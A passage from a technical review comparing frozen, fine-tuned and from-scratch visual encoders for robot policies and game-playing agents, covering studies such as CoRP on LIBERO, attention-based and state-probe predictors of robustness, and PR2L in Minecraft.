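Imitation learning produced steadier results, with R3M best overall. The third method also starts from a demonstration but uses the encoder to calculate a reward. In its simplest form, the reward is

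r = −‖f(o) − f(g)‖²

where f(o) is the feature vector of the current image and f(g) that of the demonstration's final image. The agent earns more as its view comes to resemble the goal. Hu and colleagues used a more elaborate version that compares whole sequences of images. R3M now ranked second to last, with 25% success. An encoder called MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches of photographs, scored close to zero, because its features made nearly every frame of a demonstration look equally similar to every other frame. MAE's features still contained usable information, but the distance between them said little about progress on the task.

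To explain the imitation results, Hu and colleagues used a linear probe, a single layer trained to predict object positions and joint angles from the frozen features. In the kitchen tasks, encoders with lower prediction error tended to produce more successful policies (the correlation between error and success was −0.78).

### The dispute over model-based RL

Model-based RL algorithms such as DreamerV3 train the policy on the predictions of a learned world model. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) replaces the image encoder in DreamerV3 and a similar algorithm, TD-MPC2, with a frozen pretrained encoder followed by a trained linear layer. On ten tasks, it compares CLIP, DINOv2, R3M, VC-1 and several other pretrained encoders with encoders trained from scratch.

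The agents trained for 3 to 5 million steps, in scenes where the colours, sizes or arrangements of objects varied from episode to episode. Schneider and colleagues held back 20% of these variations for testing. Training from scratch was usually at least as fast as using a pretrained encoder, and gave the best average scores on the held-back variations. Even encoders pretrained on images of the same tasks did worse. Among the pretrained encoders, those trained on more diverse images tended to generalise better to the held-back variations.

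Schneider and colleagues looked for the cause in the predictions of agents trained to swing up a pendulum. Encoders that led to larger errors in predicting rewards tended to have lower task scores (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state were almost unrelated to task scores. Pretraining on photographs doesn't train an encoder to distinguish a nearly upright pendulum from an upright one, but an encoder trained along with the agent can learn to. This explanation is reasonable, though it rests on one simple task, and one of the pretrained encoders predicted rewards well but still performed poorly.

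Jones and colleagues returned to the question in September 2025. They suspected that the test scenes had been too similar to the training scenes. An agent trained with cubes in many colours has already had to learn to ignore colour, so one more colour is a mild change. They kept DreamerV3 but tested it on kinds of change that never occurred in training. A robot arm that had learned to pick up objects from a light wooden table had to pick them up from a dark one, and a car that had learned to drive in clear weather had to drive in fog, rain and darkness.

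With new objects and positions on the familiar table, they got the same result as Schneider and colleagues: training from scratch worked best. On the dark table, the result reversed. They measured performance as

G_norm = (G_agent − G_random) / (G_max − G_random)

so an agent that acts at random scores 0. The from-scratch agent's score fell by 106%, which means that it did worse than acting at random. It tended to turn its wrist camera away from the table. With a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder, the score fell by only 28%. In the driving task, the from-scratch agent lost 79% of its score in mildly bad weather and 87% in the worst conditions, compared with 6% and 33% for an agent with frozen DINOv2.

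Jones and colleagues also varied how much of the encoder they trained. Partial fine-tuning updated only the last quarter of the layers and full fine-tuning updated all of them, both at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the agent. On the familiar table, more fine-tuning meant better performance. On the dark table, the fully fine-tuned agents failed as the agent trained from scratch did, while the frozen and partly fine-tuned ones kept most of their scores. Across two encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, and two environments, partial fine-tuning gave the best average score under the hardest change in three of the four cases. The exception was DINOv2 in the driving task, where freezing worked better.

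Each configuration had only three seeds, so the small differences between frozen and partly fine-tuned encoders are uncertain, but a fall below random performance is hard to attribute to chance. A bigger weakness is that the from-scratch encoder received smaller images (128 by 128 pixels instead of 224 by 224), and the comparison didn't include a method trained from scratch on heavily altered images, such as SVEA. Such training might have prevented part of the collapse on the dark table.

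No pretrained encoder made learning faster, whether frozen or fine-tuned. The fine-tuning result counts against Schneider and colleagues' earlier suggestion that frozen features slow learning because the agent can't adjust them.

### CoRP and the cost of freezing

Chen, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of freezing more directly in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (October 2026). They built a small policy called CoRP and changed one part of its vision system at a time. CoRP has 49 million parameters, 22 million of them in a small DINOv2 encoder. A language encoder processes the instruction, and a separate network generates 12 actions at a time from the visual features, the instruction and the robot's joint state.

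CoRP was tested on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. The tasks form four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In Spatial, the robot moves a bowl to a plate from different starting places. In Object, it puts a named item in a basket. In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction differs. The Long tasks have several steps. The policy learns all 40 tasks from demonstrations, then attempts each one 50 times.

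All the encoders in this table except the frozen one were trained along with the policy. ResNet-34 is an older kind of network, about the same size as the DINOv2 encoder. R² comes from a probe of the features.

| Encoder | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 98.2% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| DINOv2, frozen | – | – | – | – | 77.2% | 0.24 |
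| Same network, random start | 84.4% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 46.4% | 78.1% | 0.59 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet | 85.4% | 98.8% | 37.0% | 76.8% | 74.5% | 0.73 |
| ResNet-34, random start | 91.2% | 97.8% | 72.8% | 66.6% | 82.1% | 0.54 |

Freezing DINOv2 instead of fine-tuning it lowered performance by 19.8 points and removed the entire benefit of pretraining. The 0.9-point difference between the frozen and randomly initialized encoders is too small to be meaningful with 2,000 trials per policy. The 19-point differences from the fine-tuned encoder are far larger than the uncertainty from the trials, although each policy was trained only once.

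Pretraining didn't guarantee a good result, even with fine-tuning. The ResNet did worse with ImageNet weights than with random ones, mainly because the pretrained version failed most of the Goal tasks. A small classifier attached to the policy identified the right task every time, so confusion about the instruction doesn't explain the failures. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy lacked the visual detail to carry the task out. They did not test a network of DINOv2's type pretrained on labelled photographs, so DINOv2's advantage could come from its training method or from a combination of network type and pretraining that many other encoders share.

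### What the probe measures

To find out how much the features reveal about the right action, Chen and colleagues froze each trained vision system and trained a small network to predict the demonstrator's next chunk of actions from its visual output. The probe learned from 80% of the demonstrations and made predictions for the other 20%. They scored it with

R² = 1 − ‖â − a‖² / ‖a − ā‖²

where a is the demonstrator's actual chunk of actions, â is the prediction and ā is the average chunk. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With the fine-tuned encoder, the probe scored 0.81, and with the frozen one 0.24. DINOv2's pretrained features may record that there is a mug on the table without making it easy to tell how far the gripper is from the handle.

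The probe scores don't fully explain the success rates, however. The pretrained ResNet has a much higher R² than the randomly initialized one but succeeds less often. The frozen DINOv2 policy has by far the lowest R² but succeeds about as often as the same network with random initialization, at 0.59. One possible reason is that the probe predicts actions only along the demonstrator's path, while a robot also has to recover when it strays. Another is that the policies had trained on all the demonstrations, including the 20% set aside for the probe. A fine-tuned encoder could have memorized some of those images, which would inflate its score more than a frozen encoder's.

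### From 256 visual tokens to 48

In CoRP, DINOv2 produces 256 tokens for each camera image, one per patch. The policy compresses them into 48 before passing them on. It does this with 48 learned queries, each of which collects information from whichever patches match it best. The instruction adjusts the queries first:

Q′ = Q · (1 + γ(u)) + η(u)

Here u is a vector that represents the instruction, and γ and η are learned functions that scale and shift each query. The queries can therefore collect different details from the same image for "open the drawer" than for "put the bowl on the stove".

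Compression raised the average success rate from 83.2% to 97.0%. Most of the gain came from the Goal tasks, where success rose from 55.8% to 95.8%, while the Object tasks showed no improvement. When Chen and colleagues kept the image the same but swapped in another task's instruction, the 48 compressed tokens changed by 49.7%. The 256 uncompressed tokens changed by only 5.4%, although the instruction could adjust them too, so the action network had to find the relevant details itself.

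The benefit seems to come more from selecting information according to the instruction than from having fewer tokens. Adding a different compression method to the 48 tokens, one that penalizes every token for carrying information regardless of the instruction, cut success on the Goal tasks to 33.0%. The experiment doesn't show whether 48 is a particularly good number, because the paper reports no test of other token counts and the 256-token version also lacked the query layer.

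### What LIBERO leaves out

CoRP's 97.0% nearly matches the 97.1% of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model with 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues took rival systems' scores from other papers, where the training data and tuning may have differed, so the comparison shows that a small policy can do well on LIBERO but not why. The comparisons among versions of CoRP are better evidence because the action network and training procedure stayed the same.

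LIBERO's test scenes also follow the same distribution as its demonstrations, so a policy can score well without handling a new table or new lighting. CoRP's second benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, comes closer to testing this. On its 50 two-armed tasks, CoRP succeeded 75.8% of the time in clean scenes and 73.4% in scenes with random clutter, textures and lighting. But 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations came from such randomized scenes, so training had already covered these kinds of variation.

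On real two-armed robots, CoRP picked up a cup and put it on a plate in all 12 trials, and in 8 out of 8 when someone moved the cup or plate partway through. The policy had first trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and no other policy attempted the same tasks, so these trials provide little evidence about the value of DINOv2.

### Why freezing helps in some tests and hurts in others

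An encoder trained on a task learns whatever helps predict the right action in the training images. If the table is always light wood, the encoder can use the wood grain as a landmark, which works as long as the table stays the same. A frozen encoder has learned from photographs with many kinds of table, so a new table changes its features less, but those features may not distinguish positions precisely enough for the task. Fine-tuning adds the missing precision, but if it goes far enough, it also teaches the encoder to rely on the wood grain.

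This would explain why CoRP gained 20 points from fine-tuning on LIBERO while PIE-G got worse. With a video background, fine-tuning lowered PIE-G's score from 600 to 455 in Walker Walk and from 852 to 771 in Walker Stand. Jones and colleagues found both effects in one experiment, where fully fine-tuned agents did better than frozen ones on the familiar table but much worse on the dark one. The more they fine-tuned the encoders, the less accurately the encoders classified ImageNet photographs, so the encoders had been losing some of what they learned in pretraining. Other researchers look for properties of an encoder that predict whether it will cope with a new scene, such as how well its attention outlines objects.

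The amount of training data also matters, but it explains less. An encoder trained from scratch has much less to learn from in 25 demonstrations than in millions of RL steps, which fits the opposite results of Parisi and Schneider. But in the navigation task, Parisi's from-scratch policies had about 2.1 million training images and still did worse than those with pretrained encoders. Hansen and colleagues used the same demonstrations and made training from scratch competitive just by shifting the images, so more variety in the images can partly make up for having few of them.

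CoRP's results favour fine-tuning the whole encoder for a robot that will work in one fixed scene. The evidence favours freezing most of the encoder if the robot will meet unfamiliar tables or weather, though that evidence comes mainly from RL in simulation. Chen and colleagues did not try training only the last few layers, or test CoRP's frozen and fine-tuned encoders in altered scenes such as those of LIBERO-Plus, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point gain would remain after a change of table.

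## Predicting which image encoder survives a changed scene

Trying every encoder to choose one to keep mostly frozen is slow. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) needed about 30 hours to train and test a policy on one encoder in MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks. They propose a four-minute test of the encoder alone, which measures how accurately a simple network can recover facts such as an object's position from the encoder's features. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, had earlier proposed checking whether the encoder's attention outlines objects. When Dong and colleagues compared their test with a segmentation test, segmentation hardly predicted success, so the two studies seem to contradict each other.

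### Fifteen encoders in altered scenes

Burns and colleagues froze 15 encoders and trained small policies on their features, using ten demonstrations per task. Five tasks, such as opening a microwave, took place in a simulated kitchen, and five, such as hammering a nail, took place in MetaWorld. They then changed the lighting or the textures, or added one, three or nine household objects as distractors. Each task used three seeds and two camera angles, which gave 60 policies per encoder. They tested each policy in ten kinds of altered scene, for a total of 9,000 evaluations.

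Four of the encoders came from research on robot control: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. R3M and VIP clearly beat the standard encoders in the training scenes, but the best of the four ranked only seventh overall. One version of MVP fell from 39.9% success in the training scenes to 6.6% in the altered ones.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the ranking either. DINOv2 was trained on more than 100 times as many images as its predecessor DINO, yet it did worse in both the original and the altered scenes. Six of the seven best encoders in the altered scenes were vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches. The ResNets did slightly worse on average.

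### Scoring an attention map

A vision transformer has a summary token that gathers information from the image patches, giving each patch a weight. In the last layer, these weights form an attention map, which shows which parts of the image contribute most to the summary. In some encoders that were never trained to segment images, the map still roughly outlines the main object. Burns and colleagues call this emergent segmentation.

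To measure it, they averaged the maps from the layer's parallel attention heads, enlarged the result and converted it into a mask. They did this for photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, and compared each mask with the correct one using the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of pixels in the encoder's mask, and B is the set in the correct mask. The index is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

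Suppose an object covers 40 patches and the encoder's mask covers 50, of which 30 lie on the object. The union is 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 patches, so J = 30/60 = 0.5. If the mask also covers another 20 patches on a nearby sugar box, the overlap stays at 30 but the union grows to 80, and J falls to 0.375.

The test requires no robot images or training. But it works only for vision transformers, so it can't score R3M or VIP, which are ResNets.

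### How well the attention score predicted success

Among the study's ten vision transformers, those with a higher Jaccard index had clearly higher success rates in altered scenes. The index predicted the encoders' ranking and the size of the differences between them better than three alternatives: success in the training scenes, ImageNet accuracy, and shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by shape rather than texture.

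ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor for these encoders, probably because it measures how well the features identify the kind of object in a photograph. An encoder can do well at that by using texture or background, both of which the experimenters changed. Controlling a gripper also requires the object's location, which a correct category doesn't provide.

The comparison with ImageNet accuracy wasn't quite even, because Burns and colleagues could calculate that accuracy for only seven of the ten vision transformers. The other three had no published ImageNet classifier. All three had learned by filling in masked patches, and one was the version of MVP whose success rate collapsed. Some of the Jaccard index's advantage may come from including these three models. Shape bias looked promising for ResNets, but only three ResNets had the classifier needed to measure it.

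The encoders with the highest Jaccard index also kept the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew, even though an encoder whose attention outlines objects might outline distractors too. In one example from Burns and colleagues, distractors cut success by 37% for an encoder whose attention outlines objects and by 85% for one whose attention doesn't. When a sugar box appeared in the scene, MVP's attention moved towards it.

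The real-robot check compared two encoders on ALOHA, a two-armed robot that learned to pick up a screwdriver from 50 demonstrations. In testing, the screwdriver was in a new position and the light came from another direction. The policy that started from MoCo-v3, which has a high attention score, succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, while the one that started from MVP failed all 10. The MVP policy couldn't locate the screwdriver. The MoCo-v3 policy located it reliably but often grasped it at the wrong point.

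If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. MoCo-v3 and MVP also differ in their training images and training method, so the result doesn't show that segmentation caused the gap.

### Reading the state of the scene from the features

Dong and colleagues started from the broader idea that a useful encoder should preserve everything about the scene that might matter for acting in it. Hu and colleagues had already found that encoders whose features revealed object positions and joint angles led to better policies for kitchen tasks. Dong and colleagues added to this list of properties and tested nine encoders: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2, MoCo-v3, MAE, R3M, two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

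A simulator can supply the correct state of every scene. For each object, the list contains its position, orientation, bounding-box dimensions and material. For the scene as a whole, it contains the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the gripper's pose. The probe recovers these values in two steps:

1. It averages the frozen encoder's features inside each object's bounding box, which the simulator also supplies. For the scene-wide values, it averages the features over the whole image.
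2. A single linear layer converts each average into predictions. It learns from the simulator's correct values, while the encoder stays unchanged.

For categories such as material, the raw score r is the share of correct predictions. For measurements such as position, r is the negative mean squared error, so a higher value is always better. The final score for encoder m is

S(m) = (1/|A|) Σₐ (r(m, a) − minₐ) / (maxₐ − minₐ)

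where A is the set of state variables, and minₐ and maxₐ are the lowest and highest raw scores that any of the tested encoders achieved on variable a. Each variable therefore contributes between 0 for the worst encoder and 1 for the best. If three encoders predict position with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, they receive 1, 0.75 and 0.

Because of this scaling, an encoder's score depends on the other encoders in the test. If all of them predict the lighting almost perfectly, the scaling still stretches their tiny differences to the full range from 0 to 1, so these count as much as large differences in how well the encoders predict position. Adding a very poor encoder to the set can change the ranking of the rest.

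### Correlations in three simulators

To find out whether the score predicts success, Dong and colleagues trained policies on all nine frozen encoders, with 50 demonstrations per task. The tasks came from RoboCasa, which has realistic kitchens and supplied 24 of them, and SimplerEnv, which imitates the laboratory scenes of two real robots, a Google robot and a small arm called WidowX. The table shows how strongly results on four encoder tests correlated with policy success. The segmentation test trains a small network to predict object masks from the frozen features. The five-demonstration test trains a policy on much less data.

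| Simulator | State score | Segmentation | Five demonstrations | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.87 | −0.48 | 0.62 | −0.66 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.69 | 0.05 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.04 | 0.35 | −0.02 |

The state score had the highest correlation in every simulator. Dong and colleagues also measured each encoder's worst ranking mistake, which is the largest gap in success rate between that encoder and any other that the score placed in the wrong order relative to it. These mistakes averaged 3.5 percentage points for the state score and 10.5 for segmentation.

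With 100 trial runs per task instead of five, the five-demonstration test's correlation in MetaWorld rose to 0.89, above the state score's. But the test then took about ten hours per encoder and still did poorly in the other simulators.

No encoder was best in every environment. The classifiers trained on ImageNet did well in MetaWorld, which has simple graphics, while DINO and DINOv2 did well in RoboCasa. R3M was strong in SimplerEnv. Dong and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on robot images, but Nair and colleagues trained R3M on videos of people.

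The average can also mislead. In the WidowX scenes, MAE was the best encoder at predicting some of the variables that had little to do with success but poor at predicting the more informative ones, so its state score was too high. Choosing the right variables for each simulator would help. Orientation and joint angles alone gave a correlation of 0.87 in MetaWorld, and position and shape gave 0.85 in RoboCasa. But Dong and colleagues found these combinations by testing them against known success rates, which a user with a new task wouldn't have.

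### The real arm

The real-robot test used a different arm, an xArm6, and two tasks copied from the WidowX simulator: putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes. Dong and colleagues trained policies with five of the encoders and ran 100 trials per task. The state scores from the simulator correlated with real success at 0.71. They also computed scores without a simulator, by estimating the correct states from real images with a 3D object detector, but the correlation was lower, at 0.53.

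With 100 trials per task, each success rate is far more precise than in the ALOHA test, but five encoders are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.5 to 0.98, so this test alone can't establish that the score works on real robots. Even with nine encoders, the interval for MetaWorld's correlation of 0.69 runs from 0.05 to 0.93. The agreement across several simulators is more persuasive than any single correlation, though the same nine encoders appear in each.

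### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies use the same name for different measurements. Burns and colleagues examined where an unmodified encoder's attention falls on ordinary photographs, while Dong and colleagues trained an additional network to draw masks on simulator images. An encoder could keep enough detail for that network to find every object even if its own attention falls on the background. The poor results for segmentation in the table are therefore weak evidence about the attention score, which Dong and colleagues did not calculate.

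The state probe also relies on the simulator to supply a box around each object, so it tests how much the features reveal about an object whose location in the image is already known. It doesn't test the step that the attention score measures, which is finding the object among distractors.

The two groups also tried to predict different outcomes. Burns and colleagues studied which policies would keep working after a change in appearance, while most of Dong and colleagues' correlations concern policies tested in scenes that looked like their training scenes. The exception is RoboCasa, where training and test scenes differ greatly. It was also the only simulator where the segmentation test had a clearly positive correlation. This fits Burns and colleagues' result, but Dong and colleagues attribute the correlation to RoboCasa's need for precise object localization, and one simulator isn't enough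 to tell the two explanations apart.

The policies also differed. Burns and colleagues trained a small network separately for each task, while Dong and colleagues trained a single diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, for all the tasks in a simulator. This difference probably matters less, since the state score still correlated with success when Dong and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with a simpler network. Neither study compared the two scores directly by calculating both for the same encoders and testing the policies under new lighting and textures.

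### Changing the encoder or its summary

A correlation across nine or ten encoders doesn't show that better segmentation or state prediction causes better behaviour, because the encoders also differ in size, data and training method. Changing one property and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders in MetaWorld with and without the additional objective of predicting the simulator's state. The objective raised success rates for all five, by 2.8 points for DINOv2 and up to 7.2 points for MoCo-v3. Training on state prediction first and the task afterwards helped less than training on both together. These results support the idea that state information helps cause success, though the experiment didn't compare state prediction with another additional objective, such as predicting masks.

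In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained policies on ten MetaWorld tasks using 14 frozen encoders. They replaced each encoder's standard summary of the image with the output of an added layer, which has a trainable query that learns which patches to draw on. CoRP's queries work in a similar way.

The added layer raised average success only slightly in the original scenes, from 63.1% to 66.4%. With new tabletop textures and lighting, it helped in nearly every task and in some cases tripled the success rate. A policy with the same number of additional parameters but no such layer didn't perform as well. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), a later paper on the method, also reports gains on a real robot over standard ways of summarizing the patches.

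This supports the idea behind the attention score, that a policy copes better when its input comes from the relevant objects. However, encoders trained with masked patches, including MAE, VC-1 and DINOv2, gained the most from the new layer, while CLIP and a standard ImageNet classifier did not benefit. The masked encoders' patch features apparently contained usable information that their standard summaries obscured. An encoder with a poor attention score may therefore still be a good choice if the policy learns how to combine the patches itself.

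Tsagkas and colleagues found another weakness in frozen features, which barely distinguish moments that look alike but require opposite actions. For example, when a gripper descends to a cube and then lifts it, the images on the way down and up are nearly identical. Adding a numerical code for the current time step raised average success for all 14 encoders, from 56% to 63% overall. The attention score and the state probe both use single images, so neither can measure whether a policy will distinguish the stages of a task.

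### Predicting from the size of the change

Another approach is to predict which scenes will cause trouble by measuring how much the images change. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, tested this with simulated agents that search a house for an object. They altered one visual factor at a time while keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same.

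New materials on walls, floors and ceilings lowered average success from 94% to 66%. New lighting lowered it only to 92%, and clutter had no effect. The size of the change in the image's colours had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the loss of success, largely because of the difference between repainted and unpainted houses. Among repainted houses alone, the correlation was 0.11. Replacing the goal object with another of the same type hardly changed the image's colours, but the success rate of an agent trained from scratch fell from 94% to 58%.

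The same experiment compared three frozen encoders, DINOv2, I-JEPA and MAE, each with a policy trained by PPO. In the training house, their success rates were all between 90% and 92%, too similar to predict how much they would differ once the scene changed. After all the changes together, the agent with DINOv2 succeeded 66% of the time, the one with I-JEPA 39%, and the one with MAE 26%, slightly below the 29% of an agent trained from scratch.

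The learning method mattered too. When only the surfaces changed, a PPO policy using frozen DINOv2 features succeeded 72% of the time, while a model-based agent using the same features succeeded 89%. Srivastava and colleagues note that the agents also differed in their number of trainable parameters, so the model-based agent's planning may not explain the gap. A score for the encoder alone can't predict this gap, because both agents used the same encoder.

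Measuring the change in an encoder's features instead of in the pixels gives mixed results. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) compares features from the original and altered robot set-ups. For four VLAs, success fell more when the wrist camera's features changed more. For OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, the rank correlation between feature change and loss of success was 0.02 over 31 set-ups. The measure also missed failures caused by a gripper that looked the same but had different physical properties.

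### Predicting from action errors

Once a policy exists, a developer can check how closely its actions match new demonstrations, without running the robot, but this is a weak guide to success. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, action error was a poor predictor in all four sets of tasks. *FlowScope* (2026), a study of surgical robots, altered 400 recorded images in 12 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. The predicted positions moved only 0.19 to 0.30 millimetres farther from the demonstrated ones, and these differences did not track the policies' success on the real robot. The results of probing what the policies had encoded did, which supports Dong and colleagues' approach.

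Action error may predict success better if it is measured only at critical moments. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) tests such a measure with new object positions, new backgrounds and new skills. With new positions, the measure had a rank correlation of −0.88 with success, compared with −0.77 for another error measure. With new backgrounds and table textures, the policy it selected was 1.39 percentage points worse than the best one. The study still advises caution when using such measures to judge how policies cope with visual changes.

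Other proposed predictors use the features themselves. *Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024) links higher success to features that capture the gripper and the objects needed for the task. This measure resembles the attention score but also counts the robot. *Theia Distilling Diverse Vision Foundation Models for Robot Learning* (2024) proposes a measure that needs no labels, the entropy of the sizes of an encoder's feature vectors. It hypothesizes that encoders are more useful when this entropy is higher, meaning that the sizes vary more widely.

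### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

The attention score and the main version of the state score measure frozen encoders, and fine-tuning can reverse the encoders' ranking. In MetaWorld, Dong and colleagues' policies succeeded 56.2% of the time with frozen CLIP and 65.0% with a frozen ImageNet classifier. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 76.5% with CLIP and 68.3% with the classifier. DINOv2 also improved greatly, while MoCo-v3 hardly changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's features are richer but more general, so they need more adaptation to a task.

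When Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders during the state probe, the probe score again correlated strongly with success. A developer who plans to fine-tune the encoder should therefore do so during the probe too. The choice is harder for changed scenes, because Jones and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can make an agent less robust. Dong and colleagues' fine-tuning results come from MetaWorld's ordinary scenes, so they don't show whether the score from a fine-tuned encoder would predict that loss of robustness.

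## Minecraft and other three-dimensional games

DINOv2, CLIP and most other pretrained encoders were trained mainly on photographs, and many video games look very different. A Minecraft spider, for example, is a cluster of black blocks with bright red eyes, so features learned from photographs of real spiders may not transfer to it.

### Frozen encoders in three games

In *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared 22 ways of encoding the screen. Ten used frozen pretrained encoders. The other 12 were six networks trained from scratch, each with and without augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. A small policy with a memory then learned from recorded human play.

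In Minecraft, the agent trained on 40 minutes of play and had to chop a tree within a minute. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO), it trained on 45 minutes of play, then stood in one place and shot approaching enemies. In Minecraft Dungeons, which shows the character from above, it trained on 8 hours of play and had to fight through a whole level. The table gives averages over three seeds for some of the encoders in the first two games.

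| Encoder | Minecraft, success rate | CS:GO, kills per minute |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 32.0% | 5.5 |
| DINOv2, medium | 25.3% | 3.0 |
| CLIP, medium | 11.3% | 6.0 |
| Vision transformer from scratch | 24.3% | 0.2 |
| ResNet from scratch | 12.7% | 0.4 |
| ResNet from scratch, augmented | 10.0% | 17.4 |

The large DINOv2 had the highest score in Minecraft, and the medium one did best in Minecraft Dungeons. The choice of pretrained encoder mattered a great deal in Minecraft, where the medium DINOv2 only matched the best network trained from scratch and CLIP did much worse. In CS:GO, the augmented ResNet, which was trained from scratch, made 17.4 kills per minute, while no pretrained encoder got above 6.0. A person who doesn't play games made 14.3.

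This is odd, because CS:GO looks more like a photograph than the other two games. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that pretrained features miss enemies who barely stand out from the grey background. Image augmentation is probably a bigger reason for the result. Without it, the same ResNet made 0.4 kills per minute, and the best from-scratch network made 6.8, about the same as the best pretrained encoder. The frozen encoders processed each training image once, in advance, so their policies apparently never trained on augmented images. Hansen and colleagues found something similar when they shifted robot images by a few pixels. In Minecraft, augmentation lowered the scores of four of the six from-scratch networks, so it doesn't give the same reason to doubt DINOv2's lead there.

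Pretraining didn't help more when there was less training data. With three and a half minutes of Minecraft play, the two DINOv2 policies succeeded 15% and 17% of the time, and two policies trained from scratch succeeded 10% and 17% of the time. With so little data, the policy may limit performance more than the encoder does. Freezing the encoder saved a lot of computing. Storing the large DINOv2's features in advance cut the time for 2,500 training steps from 280 minutes to less than five, compared with about 11 minutes for the ResNet.

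### A question about every frame

A frozen encoder produces the same features whether the agent is hunting spiders or milking cows. Chen, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the features depend on the task by asking a VLM a question about each image. Their method, PR2L, works like this in Minecraft:

1. The program sends the current frame and a fixed question, such as "Is there a cow in this image?", to a frozen VLM called InstructBLIP.
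2. The VLM writes an answer.
3. The program throws the answer away. It keeps the embeddings, which are the vectors that the VLM's last few layers computed for the image, the question and the answer.
4. A small transformer layer condenses these embeddings into a single vector, because their number varies with the length of the answer.
5. The policy uses that vector, along with the agent's pose and previous action, to choose what to do. PPO trains the policy and the transformer layer on the game's rewards.

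Chen and colleagues ask the VLM what is in the image, not what the agent should do. To choose the wording, they tested candidate questions on a small set of labelled screenshots. Adding the sentence "Spiders in Minecraft are black" helped the VLM detect spiders, but similar hints about cows and sheep made detection worse. Later RL runs followed the same pattern, so the small test was a useful guide.

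### Why a wrong answer can still help

To write a word, a VLM converts an embedding into a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one, which loses most of the information in the embedding. Suppose a VLM is asked whether there is a spider in view. It might give "yes" a probability of 40% when a spider is half hidden behind a tree, and 5% when the field is empty. It answers "no" both times, but the embeddings differ. If the difference is consistent, a policy can learn from rewards to walk towards the tree in the first case, whether or not the VLM can put the difference into words.

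An ablation supports this explanation. A policy that was told correctly whether the target was in view did worse than PR2L, so the embeddings must have contained more than a yes or no. Performance also fell when Chen and colleagues left out the question or stopped the VLM before it wrote an answer, so generating the answer helps even though nobody reads it.

### Cows, spiders and endermen

Chen and colleagues counted successes in six Minecraft tasks. Each figure is the mean of the middle half of 16 training runs. In the third column, the policy received features from the same VLM's image encoder, without the language model. In the fourth column, the VLM suggested an action and the policy learned to improve on it. MineCLIP is a model trained on Minecraft videos.

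| Task | PR2L | Image encoder only | Suggested action | VC-1 | MineCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 223.4 | 95.2 | 128.6 | 96.6 | 194.4 |
| Shear a sheep | 37.0 | 23.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 23.1 |
| Fight a spider | 97.6 | 51.2 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 176.9 |
| Fight a zombie | 24.6 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 56.6 |
| Fight an enderman | 52.2 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 27.2 | 72.1 |
| Fight a pigman | 46.4 | 36.8 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 189.0 |

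PR2L outscored the plain image encoder in every task except the enderman fight, where they tied. Both policies had the same visual information, because the VLM's language model takes that encoder's output as its input. The gain therefore came from how the language model processed the features when prompted with a question.

Chen and colleagues also compared PR2L with two other models trained on Minecraft play, VPT and STEVE-1. Counting MineCLIP, the three models beat PR2L in 10 of 18 comparisons, but none of those involved cows or sheep. Minecraft's cows and sheep look fairly like real ones, its spiders and zombies are more stylized, and its endermen and pigmen exist only in the game. The VLM had never been trained on Minecraft video, so it probably had the least useful knowledge of endermen and pigmen.

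The gains over the plain encoder mostly fit this explanation. They were largest for cows, where PR2L had 2.3 times as many successes, and smallest for endermen and pigmen. However, the tasks also differ in difficulty and in what the agent has to do, and six tasks are too few to separate these influences.

### Step-by-step reasoning in unfamiliar houses

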